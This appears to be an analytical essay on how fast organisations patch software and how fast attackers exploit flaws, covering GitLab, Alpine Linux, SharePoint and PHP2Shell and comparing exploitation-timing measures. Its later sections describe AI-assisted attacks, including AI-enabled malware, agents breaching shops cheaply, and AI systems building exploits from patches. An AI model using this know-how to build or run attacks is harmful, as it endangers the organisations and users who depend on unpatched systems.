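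Downtime is expensive in most businesses and can be dangerous in a hospital. An engineer patching a surgical device once forgot to warn staff about an extra interruption, which led to an emergency. In another case, engineers took one server offline without realising that another depended on it, and both stopped working.

### More fixes to deal with

The number of published flaws rose sharply in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Six issuers accounted for two-thirds of the annual increase, among them Microsoft, Oracle and the Linux kernel project, whose software many organisations run.

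The share of flaws rated critical or high also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. If unscored records had the same share, there were about 9,500 such flaws in October, compared with about 1,800 a month a year earlier.

Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, and that it credits AI with helping to find so many. Microsoft bundles the fixes for each version of Windows into a monthly update, so an administrator's workload grows more slowly than the number of flaws. However, each bundle changes more code and may need more testing.

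Judging which flaws are urgent gets harder as the list grows. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that only one of November's flaws was known to be under attack. It affected Outlook and had a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, so an administrator who worked strictly by severity would have dealt with the 63 critical flaws first. September's 974 flaws had not led to a large number of attacks either. Researchers quoted in *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (Kapko, 2026) advised customers to concentrate on their own areas of risk.

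Administrators also get less help assessing flaws than they used to. The US standards agency NIST adds details such as severity scores and affected products to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. It used to aim to do this for every record, but since 15 April 2026 it has done so automatically only for flaws that meet certain criteria, such as being in the KEV catalogue (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST's Harold Booth said that month that the agency could not keep up and that its backlog was growing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

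### Careless delay and reasonable delay

Waiting can be sensible because patches are sometimes faulty. *Not as easy as just update* cites a 2007 survey of 50 administrators who put the average failure rate at 8.6%. At that rate, an organisation that installed 20 patches a month would get one or two faulty ones. The paper also cites a 2002 model by Beattie and colleagues, in which the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after release, once other users had found the errors and the vendor had corrected them.

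Both results are old, and patches may have improved. In the 2021 survey, 24% of administrators said the main reason for their testing arrangements was that errors were rare. The best waiting time also depends on how soon attacks begin, so a delay that made sense in 2002 may be too long if a working exploit now appears within hours.

Munasinghe's counts of patch delays at one organisation can be roughly divided by cause. About a fifth of the delays came from protecting working systems: handling dependencies between programs, dealing with faulty patches, assessing a patch's impact and limiting downtime. Another fifth came from lapses such as unclear responsibilities, late internal reports and poor planning. The rest are harder to classify because waiting for approval, for example, can keep patching from clashing with surgery, or can simply mean that the request is sitting in somebody's inbox.

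*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on how AI affects attackers and less-protected organisations, advises companies to measure how long patches take to reach every machine and then to separate essential safeguards from "bureaucratic inertia". One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company learns anything about the patch while it waits. It may find a fault by running the patch on a few servers for three days, but it learns nothing about the patch by waiting five weeks for a reply to a scheduling request.

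The health agency seems to have reduced its backlog without giving up testing. Its security adviser said the average server went from 75 high-risk vulnerabilities in 2016 to five by the time of the study, and credited much of the drop to the fortnightly meetings. Munasinghe had no comparison group, so other changes may have helped, but the meetings do not put working systems at risk.

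## Are managed services patched faster?

Managed services were mostly patched faster in the cases with public dates. GitLab sells its software both as a managed service and for customers to install themselves. For five security updates it released in 2026, it had already patched its main service by the time self-hosted customers could download the fix. It is unclear how far this holds for other vendors, because few publish the dates when they patch their own servers. No representative comparison of managed and self-hosted software seems to exist.

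The fairest comparison is between managed and self-hosted versions of the same product, since the vendor and much of the code are the same. Comparing a managed payroll service with a self-hosted firewall would not separate the effect of who installs the patch from the other differences between the products.

### GitLab in 2026

Companies use GitLab to store source code, run the automated jobs that test and release it, and hold the passwords and keys those jobs need. An attacker who takes over a GitLab server may therefore be able to reach the company's other systems. Customers can install GitLab on their own servers, use GitLab.com, a managed service that customers share, or pay for GitLab Dedicated, in which GitLab runs a separate copy for each customer.

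On 17 August 2026, GitLab (2026) released a critical update for self-hosted servers and told customers that GitLab.com and GitLab Dedicated were already running the patched version. The worst flaw it fixed let someone without an account change or delete public projects and user data. Three days later, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using it. Another critical flaw followed in September, and attackers began exploiting it one day after disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026).

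The most serious cases came in October. Smith (2026) reports in *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine* that GitLab's 12 October update fixed 24 flaws and that GitLab.com was already running the patched code. One flaw, CVE-2026-97229, had the maximum severity score of 10 and was in the part of the Ruby programming language that handles regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. An attacker could run code on the server by submitting a specially made pattern.

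According to CrowdSec's *GitLab Server Takeover (CVE-2026-97229)* (2026), the security company Rapid7 published a working exploit on 13 October, one day after the fix, and the first known attack began on 20 October, eight days after the fix. The attack targeted the developers of Alpine Linux, a small Linux distribution, who run their own GitLab server.

Few organisations patch servers that quickly. If GitLab's customers had patched at the same pace as Qualys' customers did in 2024–25, roughly two-thirds of the affected servers would still have been vulnerable when the attack on Alpine began. They may have patched faster, though, because the vulnerability had the maximum severity score.

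### What went wrong at Alpine Linux

According to Alpine Linux's *GitLab security incident* (2026), the Alpine team tried to patch on 13 October but mistakenly installed version 19.3.4 instead of 19.3.5, which had the fix. On 20 and 21 October, someone with a newly registered account crashed parts of the server eight times, and in four of those crashes got partway through the exploit. The attacker also downloaded Alpine's published GitLab image, presumably to tune the exploit to that build.

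On 22 October the team upgraded to 19.3.6, but the server was still vulnerable. GitLab had patched only the copy of Ruby that comes with its official packages. Alpine had built its own GitLab image with standard Ruby, whose developers did not release the fix until 23 October. The team found the problem on 26 October. The next day it closed the server to everyone except developers and build machines, and started rebuilding it.

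The wrong version number probably mattered less than the standard Ruby in the team's image, which would have left the flaw open even if the team had installed 19.3.5 on 13 October. Alpine could have switched to GitLab's packages or applied the Ruby patch by hand, but only if somebody had noticed that the GitLab upgrade was not enough.

The server stayed vulnerable for 15 days after GitLab's release, and a working exploit was public for 14 of them. The team found no evidence that the attacker's code had run, but could not rule it out because a successful exploit would have left no crash and some logs were gone. The team therefore reset every password and replaced the server's secret keys.

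GitLab.com's users did not have to do any of this. Alpine is an unusual customer, though, because for those who use GitLab's own packages, the 12 October update contained the whole fix, and a careful administrator could have installed it that day. Alpine's 15 days are therefore well documented but don't indicate the average.

The average is hard to find by other means. No count of unpatched GitLab servers after the October fixes seems to be public, and a count based on version numbers would have contained errors, such as listing Alpine's server as patched from 22 October, five days before it was.

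CrowdSec saw 102 internet addresses send requests matching the exploit between 4 and 9 November. It gives 4 November as its first sighting, but its detection rule had gone live only the day before, so attackers may already have been trying the flaw on other servers for weeks without CrowdSec noticing.

### A second fix nine days later

On 21 October GitLab fixed another flaw in the same part of Ruby, also with a severity score of 10. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reports that it affected every version back to 7.0, released in 2014. The earlier update did not fix this flaw, so administrators who had patched on 12 October had to patch again. GitLab.com already had the fix. GitLab knew of no attacks, and the flaw was not in the KEV catalogue on 22 October.

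Between 17 August and 21 October, GitLab disclosed critical flaws on at least five dates. If a server was on an affected version each time and its owner installed every fix four weeks after release, the server would have had at least one unpatched critical flaw every day for about three months.

A service that always runs the newest version gets new flaws first as well as new fixes. The same researcher reported four flaws in the Ruby component within a month, and three of them affected only version 19.2 and later. A company still running 18.11 did not have those three, but GitLab.com presumably did until GitLab fixed them.

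### SharePoint in July 2025

Customers can install SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents and running internal websites, on their own servers as SharePoint Server, or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft manages. In July 2025, attackers combined two flaws to take over self-hosted servers in an attack known as ToolShell. Researchers noticed it on 18 July, and Microsoft released fixes on 20 and 21 July. Servers with the regular 8 July updates were still vulnerable, because ToolShell bypassed the updates' fixes for two closely related flaws. Microsoft said SharePoint Online was not affected.

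Some victims could not have protected themselves by patching. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups used the main flaw as a zero-day and three more used it after the patches came out. Fast patching might not have stopped even the later groups, because attackers had copied cryptographic keys from some servers and could use them to return. Customers had to replace the keys as well as install the fix.

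SharePoint Online's users were better off, but it is unclear whether faster patching was the reason. The service may never have contained the vulnerable code, or may have been set up so that attackers could not reach it, in which case Microsoft had nothing to patch. Microsoft may instead have fixed the service earlier without announcing it, and only that would count as faster patching. Microsoft's statement that the service was unaffected is compatible with all three explanations.

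The record for self-hosted servers is also incomplete, because the Censys count did not separate patched servers from unpatched ones.

The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were in SharePoint, SAP NetWeaver and Oracle E-Business Suite. Companies use the latter two for processes such as purchasing and accounting. All three flaws were zero-days in enterprise servers that attackers could reach from the internet. But Mandiant mostly investigates break-ins on its clients' networks, so its list would tend to omit flaws in services that vendors run.

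Even before a patch for a zero-day exists, a vendor that runs the service can change the settings on all its servers or switch off the vulnerable feature on the day it learns of an attack. With self-hosted software, the vendor can only publish instructions and hope that customers see them. During the ToolShell attacks, Microsoft had to reach thousands of SharePoint administrators over a weekend.

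### Exchange, two years after the fix

Exchange, Microsoft's mail software, provides a longer record of what happens to self-hosted servers. Microsoft fixed three Exchange flaws, together known as ProxyShell, in April and May 2021, and attackers were using them widely by August. Kopriva found that two years later, retiring old machines was reducing the number of vulnerable servers more visibly than patching was.

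The vendor of a managed service decides when to retire an old version, whereas customers who run their own servers can keep it for as long as it works. But Kopriva mentions a Citrix flaw from 2019 that owners fixed fairly quickly, leaving almost no vulnerable systems, though he considers such cases exceptions.

Many organisations connect their own Exchange servers to Exchange Online. The Exchange flaw in Shadowserver's August 2025 count affected these hybrid setups. An attacker who already controlled the self-hosted server could use the flaw to gain more privileges in the customer's Exchange Online environment. Patching the self-hosted server late therefore puts these customers' managed service at risk too.

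The dates for the main cases are as follows:

| Case | Vendor's own service fixed | Fix released to self-hosted customers | First known attack | Later fall in unpatched servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, August 2026 | By 17 August | 17 August | By 20 August | Unknown |
| GitLab, first October flaw | By 12 October | 12 October | 20 October | Unknown |
| GitLab, second October flaw | By 21 October | 21 October | None known on 22 October | Unknown |
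| SharePoint, July 2025 | Service not affected | 20–21 July | By 18 July | Unknown |
| Exchange, 2021 | Unknown | April–May 2021 | By August 2021 | Sharp fall in April–May 2023, as owners retired Exchange 2013 |

### Why a vendor can patch its own service first

Much of the work that delays patching has to be done only once in a managed service. With self-hosted software, thousands of customers may each have to find the affected servers, get approval and wait for a maintenance window to apply the same fix. A vendor already knows what its own servers run, and it doesn't need each customer's permission to update them.

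The vendor also has fewer versions to deal with in a managed service. For its second October flaw, GitLab prepared fixes for seven release lines, including four it no longer normally supports. Anyone on a version between 7.0 and 18.10 had to move to 18.11.13. For a server that nobody had upgraded in years, that could mean several intermediate upgrades, each of which could break something.

Large services can also update in stages, whereas a customer with a single GitLab server has to update everything at once. GitLab said that its August update should not require downtime on installations spread over several machines. On a single server, GitLab's standard package by default stops and restarts the program for every update, however small, so the administrator may have to wait for a quiet hour to install it.

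The vendor also usually learns of the flaw first. Johan Carlsson, the researcher who found the October flaws, reported them privately through GitLab's reward programme, which gave GitLab time to fix GitLab.com before anyone else knew what to look for. GitLab had good reason to fix GitLab.com first, because self-hosted customers receive much of the same code and attackers can use their update to locate the flaws. GitLab keeps its own records of each flaw private for 90 days after the fix, but Rapid7 built its exploit for the first October flaw in a day without them.

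This head start applies only to flaws reported to the vendor. A company that hosts another vendor's software gets the fix on the same day as every other customer. For 11 days after GitLab's October update, no standard Ruby release included the fix, although any Ruby program that accepted regular expressions from untrusted users was vulnerable. Another company's managed service built on Ruby would have been in much the same position as Alpine's server.

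Running a separate copy for each customer may also slow a vendor down. In its notice of 25 February 2026, GitLab stated that GitLab.com was already running the patched version, but only that Dedicated customers did not need to take action. It used the same wording in its notice of 22 April. The Hacker News reports that Dedicated customers had the fix for the second October flaw if their copy was on certain internal builds or later. GitLab may have updated every copy before each release, but its wording does not rule out a short patch lag on Dedicated that GitLab.com did not have.

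### The clock starts when the vendor chooses

Patch lag is counted from the date a fix is released. A vendor that sells both managed and self-hosted versions of a product chooses that date, so it can always give its managed service a lag of zero or less by updating it first. Updating first gives the service an advantage against attackers who work from published fixes, but patch lag does not measure how long the service was vulnerable before the release.

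Vendors often take more than three months to release a fix after a report. Suppose a vendor patches its service 90 days after a report and releases the self-hosted update on day 100. A customer who installs the update 30 days later has a patch lag of 30 days, and the service has a lag of minus 10. After the report, the customer's server stayed vulnerable for 130 days and the service for 90. The service still does better, but the difference is much less dramatic than in the lag figures.

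During the ten days in this example, a finished fix exists but self-hosted customers can't have it. If nobody else knows of the flaw, the wait probably does little harm, and publishing the fix while millions of the service's users were still vulnerable would be worse. If an attacker has found the same flaw independently, the wait leaves self-hosted customers open to attack so that the service can be patched first. GitLab doesn't say when it patched GitLab.com, so it is not known how long it held back its October fixes.

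### What nobody can measure yet

Many flaws in managed services never receive a CVE number. The numbers mainly help customers tell which fix they need, and customers of a managed service have nothing to install. In 2024 Microsoft said it would begin publishing numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do, but the practice is far from universal. Flaws without a number are missing from the KEV catalogue, so the Verizon and Qualys studies based on it cannot show whether managed services are patched faster.

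Outsiders have few ways to check whether a managed service has been patched. Internet scans help little because the operator can fix the service without changing anything a visitor sees. Testing a live service for a flaw without permission may also be illegal. GitLab is probably right when it says that GitLab.com is already patched, because researchers in its bug bounty programme have a strong incentive to check, but the claim still comes from the vendor.

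Some governments collect the relevant data. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, has long set providers deadlines for fixing flaws and required regular reports on any that remain unfixed. These reports are not normally public, and they cover only providers that have gone through a demanding approval process, who are probably better at patching than most.

The comparison is also difficult because customers choose whether to host the software themselves. Some companies run their own GitLab server because they have strict security requirements and staff to maintain it, perhaps on a network that outsiders cannot reach. Others installed it years ago and forgot about it. If mostly careful companies move to GitLab.com, the remaining self-hosted servers will have a long average patch lag, but the companies that moved might have patched quickly anyway. Comparing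 them with that average would then exaggerate how much the move shortened their patch lag.

A vendor that sells both managed and self-hosted versions of a product could answer much of the question for that product by publishing, for each serious flaw, the dates when the flaw was reported, when the last of its managed servers received the fix, and when the self-hosted fix was released. It could also use the self-hosted servers that report back to it to estimate how many still run old versions, though the estimate would miss servers that have reporting turned off or no internet connection.

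## Are attackers already exploiting flaws sooner?

By the best-known measure, attackers now exploit flaws about ten weeks sooner than in 2018, and on average before a fix exists. But most of that change came before AI models could find flaws in real software, and figures that run into 2026 show no sudden jump. There is weaker evidence that first attacks have become more common in the month after a flaw is published.

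The published figures disagree partly because they start and stop the clock at different events.

### Mandiant's falling average

Google's Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first attack it knows about. According to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, the average was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. Help Net Security reports −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025, with negative values meaning that exploitation came before the patch. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's Kutscher (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is released.

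AI cannot explain most of this fall. As Lbath and colleagues point out, the average had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. It has fallen another 12 days since then, but a few unusual cases could have caused that.

A change in the mix of flaws also lowers the average. Of the 138 flaws in the 2023 analysis, attackers first exploited 97 (70%) as zero-days and 41 as N-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The zero-day share was 62% in 2021–22. Zero-days count as negative numbers in the average and N-days as positive ones, so a larger share of zero-days lowers the average even if attackers take as long as before to exploit N-days. The share may have risen partly because investigators got better at detecting zero-days.

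The average also depends heavily on which flaws Mandiant leaves out. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports that the 5-day figure excludes 15 flaws with unusually long delays, and that including them would raise the average to 47 days. These figures aren't quite consistent, because the 15 flaws would need to have averaged about 390 days to raise it that much, yet only two reportedly took more than six months. Even so, an average that changes this much when a tenth of the sample is excluded is not a precise measure of attackers' speed.

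CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims and investigators often keep the date of first exploitation private, or give only the month or quarter. The average time to exploitation also falls when investigators later find an earlier break-in. If attackers first use a flaw years after its fix, the average for that flaw's year should rise, but the analysis may already be out by then. The Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day counts may change as investigators uncover past incidents.

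The N-days are the part of Mandiant's data most useful for studying patching. In 2023, attackers exploited 5% of them within a day of disclosure, 29% (about 12 of the 41) within a week, and nearly all within six months. If AI is helping attackers turn fixes into exploits, the first-week share should be rising. The later averages of −1 and −7 days combine N-days with zero-days, so they can't show whether that share is rising.

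A working exploit does not always lead to a quick attack, either. Of the 2023 flaws with a public exploit, 75% were first attacked after the exploit was published and 25% before. Attackers used a flaw in a WordPress payment plug-in the day after an exploit appeared, but took almost three months to use one in Fortinet's VPN software. According to Mandiant, as reported by Help Net Security, the Fortinet flaw was much harder to exploit reliably because the devices had several layers of protection. An AI model that produces a demonstration exploit within hours may therefore save an attacker only part of the work.

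### How one zero-day can make the average negative

Suppose that attackers exploited five flaws in a year, with these invented dates:

| Flaw | First attack, counted from the release of the fix |
|---|---|
| A | 120 days before |
| B | 5 days after |
| C | 10 days after |
| D | 25 days after |
| E | 45 days after |

The mean of the five values is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025. But the median is 10 days after the fix, and four of the five fixes came out before the first attack. An organisation that installed every fix within four days would have patched those four flaws before they were attacked.

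If AI halved the time attackers need for flaws B to E, the mean would fall from −7 to −15.5 days. It would fall by almost the same amount if attackers did nothing differently but investigators discovered that the attacks on flaw A had started six weeks earlier than they thought. Faster patching would become more valuable only in the first case.

In real samples, the average can also mislead in the other direction. Attackers exploited 70% of the flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample before a fix existed, but the average was 5 days after the fix because slow attacks on the other 30% outweighed the zero-days. So whether the average falls before or after the fix doesn't reliably show if most fixes arrived in time.

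### From publication to the KEV catalogue

Rapid7 (2026) also reports faster exploitation, but measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. For flaws with a severity score of 7 or more, the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) adds that the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The mean is several times the median in both years because a few flaws were added very late.

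Lbath and colleagues measured the same interval over a longer period and found no trend. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the CVE record, and that share did not rise.

Rapid7's 2025 median of 5.0 days fits within this range, so the disagreement is over its 2024 median of 8.5 days. Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record, and they excluded records less than 90 days old. Rapid7 evidently kept some much later listings, since its mean could hardly have reached 61 days without them.

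The 90-day limit makes the years easier to compare. A flaw published in January 2024 had two years to reach the catalogue by January 2026, while one published in December 2025 had about a month. Without a limit, recent years tend to look faster because flaws that take longer to reach the catalogue are not yet counted. If Rapid7 did not correct for this, part of the fall from 8.5 to 5.0 days is an artefact. Two years are also too few to establish a trend.

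Rapid7's counts are harder to dismiss. The number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation doubled from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, even though attackers had probably had more time to exploit the 2024 flaws. But Rapid7 counted only seven in 2022, and a twentyfold rise in three years is so steep that better tracking probably accounts for some of it.

Every measure that ends at a KEV listing also depends on how quickly CISA works. CISA may not get evidence of exploitation until long after the first attack. If CISA confirmed attacks faster, the median would fall even if attackers had not sped up. A real speed-up by attackers could also go unnoticed if CISA took longer to confirm attacks.

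Lbath and colleagues also measured when public exploit code appeared, which does not depend on CISA. In 2026, the median was 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. If AI had made exploits easier to write and their makers published them, we would expect the code to appear sooner. The delay may have grown because the surge in new CVE records in 2026 gave researchers too many flaws to choose from. Public code is also a limited guide to what attackers are doing, since they have good reason to keep their exploits private.

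### A wider list of exploited flaws

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, keeps a much longer list of exploited flaws than CISA does. In the first half of 2026, it used deliberately vulnerable machines to record attacks on 61 flaws, only 12 of which CISA had listed. VulnCheck measures time to exploitation from the publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence of exploitation.

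Here too, the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication has not risen steadily. It was 23.6% in 2024 and 29.0% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and it fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Yet over the same period the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, and Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, concludes that attackers appear to be exploiting flaws faster. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show how both can be true:

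| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | January–June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days later | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days later | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year later | 36.2% | 29.9% |

VulnCheck's median fell partly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of its list. Those old flaws also explain why its median is 80 days while Lbath and colleagues' is under a week. If VulnCheck counted only flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, its median would be zero days in both periods, because most of those flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published.

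The second row is the most interesting for patching. VulnCheck recorded 75 flaws in six months that attackers first exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication, nearly twice the rate of 2025, which had 80 in the whole year. One would expect this increase if attackers were getting better at working from published fixes, because in most of these cases an administrator could have patched first.

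There are good reasons to be cautious about the evidence that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner. The number of CVE records grew by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so attackers had more new flaws to choose from. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those were in WordPress plug-ins, so a change in how a few WordPress security companies report attacks could shift the totals. Garrity also counts about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, including the day itself, close to the 194 and 196 he gives for 2025 and 2024. On that count, early exploitation has not increased, though more of it now comes after publication.

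The main measures differ as follows:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) and earlier analyses | Release of the fix | First known attack, including zero-days | Mean fell from 63 days (2018–19) to −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | KEV listing | Median fell from 8.5 days (2024) to 5.0 (2025) |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | KEV listing within 90 days | Median of 2–5 days every year, 2022–2026 |
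| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of exploitation, however late | Median fell from 120 days (2025) to 80 (first half of 2026) |

Mandiant's and Rapid7's figures end with 2025, VulnCheck's end in June 2026, and Lbath and colleagues' cover CVE records up to mid-July. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the model behind some of the best-known laboratory exploits, to selected partners from April. GLM 5.3, which has similar exploit-building skills and can be downloaded by anyone, came out in August. The figures therefore cannot show what happened once attackers could run such a model themselves.

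### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP caused an emergency of the kind many people had expected. PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and many organisations use it on servers they run themselves. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. They affected versions from 5.4, released in 2012, to 8.5, the current version at the time.

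The best-documented use of AI in this case was to find the flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) says that security researchers reported them after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. This contradicts the assumption behind private disclosure that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Several teams with similar AI tools had been examining the same popular code, and an attacker could have done so too.

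Word of the flaws then leaked before the fix was ready. The PHP team scheduled an emergency release for 21 October at 14:00 UTC. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of early reports, quotes Amazon's later finding that its decoy servers had received an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the release. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a smaller set of decoys received their first suspicious request on 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix.

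The same event would therefore count as −4 days or about −0.7 days in an average, depending on whose decoys the analyst used. Amazon's date is earlier because Amazon happened to be watching a server the attackers tried, not because the attackers were faster. It is also unclear whether the person behind that first attempt had seen the leak or found the flaw independently.

OffSeq recorded another type of attempt at 16:21 UTC on 21 October, a little over two hours after the scheduled release. By then the source code of the fix was public. The attackers could have worked from the fix or from leaked details, and the published timings are consistent with both. In its first 48 hours of observation, OffSeq saw attempts from nine internet addresses. Its decoys only imitate a server, so it could not test whether the attempts would have worked.

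Administrators had few good options before the release. Some people published settings that might reduce the risk, but the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard, quoted by Tsai, replied that updating PHP was the only real protection. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. The PHP team released updates for the four supported versions, and source-code fixes were available for three older ones.

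In a postmortem published on 3 December, Irei looked back at what some people were calling "Black October" and asked whether PHP2Shell was a real emergency or the security industry had overreacted. Many people had feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, but five days after the release, that had not happened on a large scale. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys by 26 October, but did not report mass exploitation.

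Some organisations do seem to have suffered break-ins. An online threat feed from OffSeq lists confirmed attacks, including some that compromised Palo Alto Networks devices. According to the feed, millions of servers remained vulnerable despite the patches. An organisation can depend on PHP without knowing it when a vendor has built it into a device, as with Palo Alto Networks, and then has to wait for that vendor's update as well.

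There had been no mass attacks by 26 October, but it is hard to tell whether the emergency measures were excessive. The flaws may have been difficult to exploit reliably, in which case some of the sites could have stayed up. Or there may have been few attacks because so many administrators patched within days and took exposed sites offline. Slower attacks on servers whose owners never patched are also possible.

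PHP2Shell is therefore good evidence that AI can shorten the time defenders have, by making it more likely that several people find the same flaw before the fix is ready. It is much weaker evidence that AI helps attackers build exploits from patches, because the first attempts came before there was a patch to study and nothing published about them establishes that the attackers used AI.

### Has AI caused real break-ins?

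Mandiant found that attackers used AI in 2025 mainly to save time on researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, queried language models as they ran, to avoid detection. Another program, QUIETVAULT, looked for AI tools already installed on a victim's machine and used them to search for files containing passwords and access tokens.

None of these examples involves attackers exploiting a flaw sooner after its fix is released. QUIETVAULT, for instance, is useful to an attacker only after a break-in. Overall, Mandiant judged that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority still came from human and systemic failures. This judgement covers only 2025, and Mandiant's clients may not be typical victims, but the company had more than 500,000 hours of investigations to draw on.

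Rapid7 gives AI a larger role. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports Rapid7's view that attackers use AI to scale up their research and automate decisions, shortening the time between exposure and exploitation. This is plausible, but Rapid7's timing figures come from publication and listing dates and don't show which attackers used AI, so the same figures could result from attackers hiring more people.

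Attacks can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. Mandiant found that the median time for one criminal group to hand access over to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This time is counted from when the first group breaks in, so it doesn't measure how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. It fell because the groups now cooperate directly, with the first installing the second's tools during the initial attack.

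There is less evidence for 2026. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of the year but mostly added to established methods. It expected AI to make exploits cheaper for skilled attackers. Lbath and colleagues cite three reports as confirmation that attackers have used AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Anthropic described an espionage campaign in November 2025, Google reported in May 2026 on attackers using AI for exploitation and initial access, and the security company Gambit reported in September 2026 that agents were breaking into hundreds of online shops at a cost of $25 per target.

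The $25 figure may matter more than the timing data. At that price, an attacker can afford to target small organisations that were not previously worth the effort, including many that patch slowly. This could greatly increase the number of victims without showing up in the timing data from Mandiant, Rapid7 and VulnCheck, which covers only the first attack on each flaw.

Even so, Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. They offer two explanations for why attack times have stayed flat while the number of known flaws has risen sharply. Defenders may be keeping up with a larger number of serious flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record. It isn't yet possible to tell from public data which explanation is right.

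Faster exploits could also have only a limited effect on the overall number of break-ins, because many start in other ways. Exploits began 32% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025 and 25% of those Rapid7 investigated. In 44% of Rapid7's cases, attackers logged in to a valid account protected only by a password, which even same-day patching does not prevent.

Even with good records, investigators find it hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. A server's logs may contain the request that exploited a flaw, but that request looks much the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit. Investigators can spot AI more easily when malware contacts a model during the attack, or when an AI company finds the activity in its own records, as Anthropic did. No AI company has such records if attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

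## How quickly can AI turn a patch into an exploit?

In three laboratory tests from 2026, AI models built working exploits for between 11% and 44% of the patched flaws they tried. Each exploit usually took a day or less and typically cost $1,000 to $2,000 in computing charges, excluding the cost of setting up the tests. In a fourth test, a model successfully attacked all six Firefox releases it targeted. The targets were browsers and operating systems, so the results apply only indirectly to the enterprise servers that organisations are slow to patch.

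Specialists used to need much longer. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which 43 people with security expertise spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, about ten hours per flaw. Reproducing a flaw means triggering it on purpose, which is only part of building an attack. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis cited by Xiao and colleagues, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in a gateway that many companies run themselves, took about two weeks. The Mandiant and Citrix Bleed figures are calendar times, so they include days when nobody was working on the exploit.

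### CVE-Genie in 2025

Ullah and colleagues built CVE-Genie, a system of several AI agents that work together to reproduce software flaws. The agents collect the vulnerable source code, the fix and any advisories, install the software, write an exploit, and write a program that checks whether the exploit worked. The researchers ran the system on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 of them (51%), in 267 software projects and 22 programming languages, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

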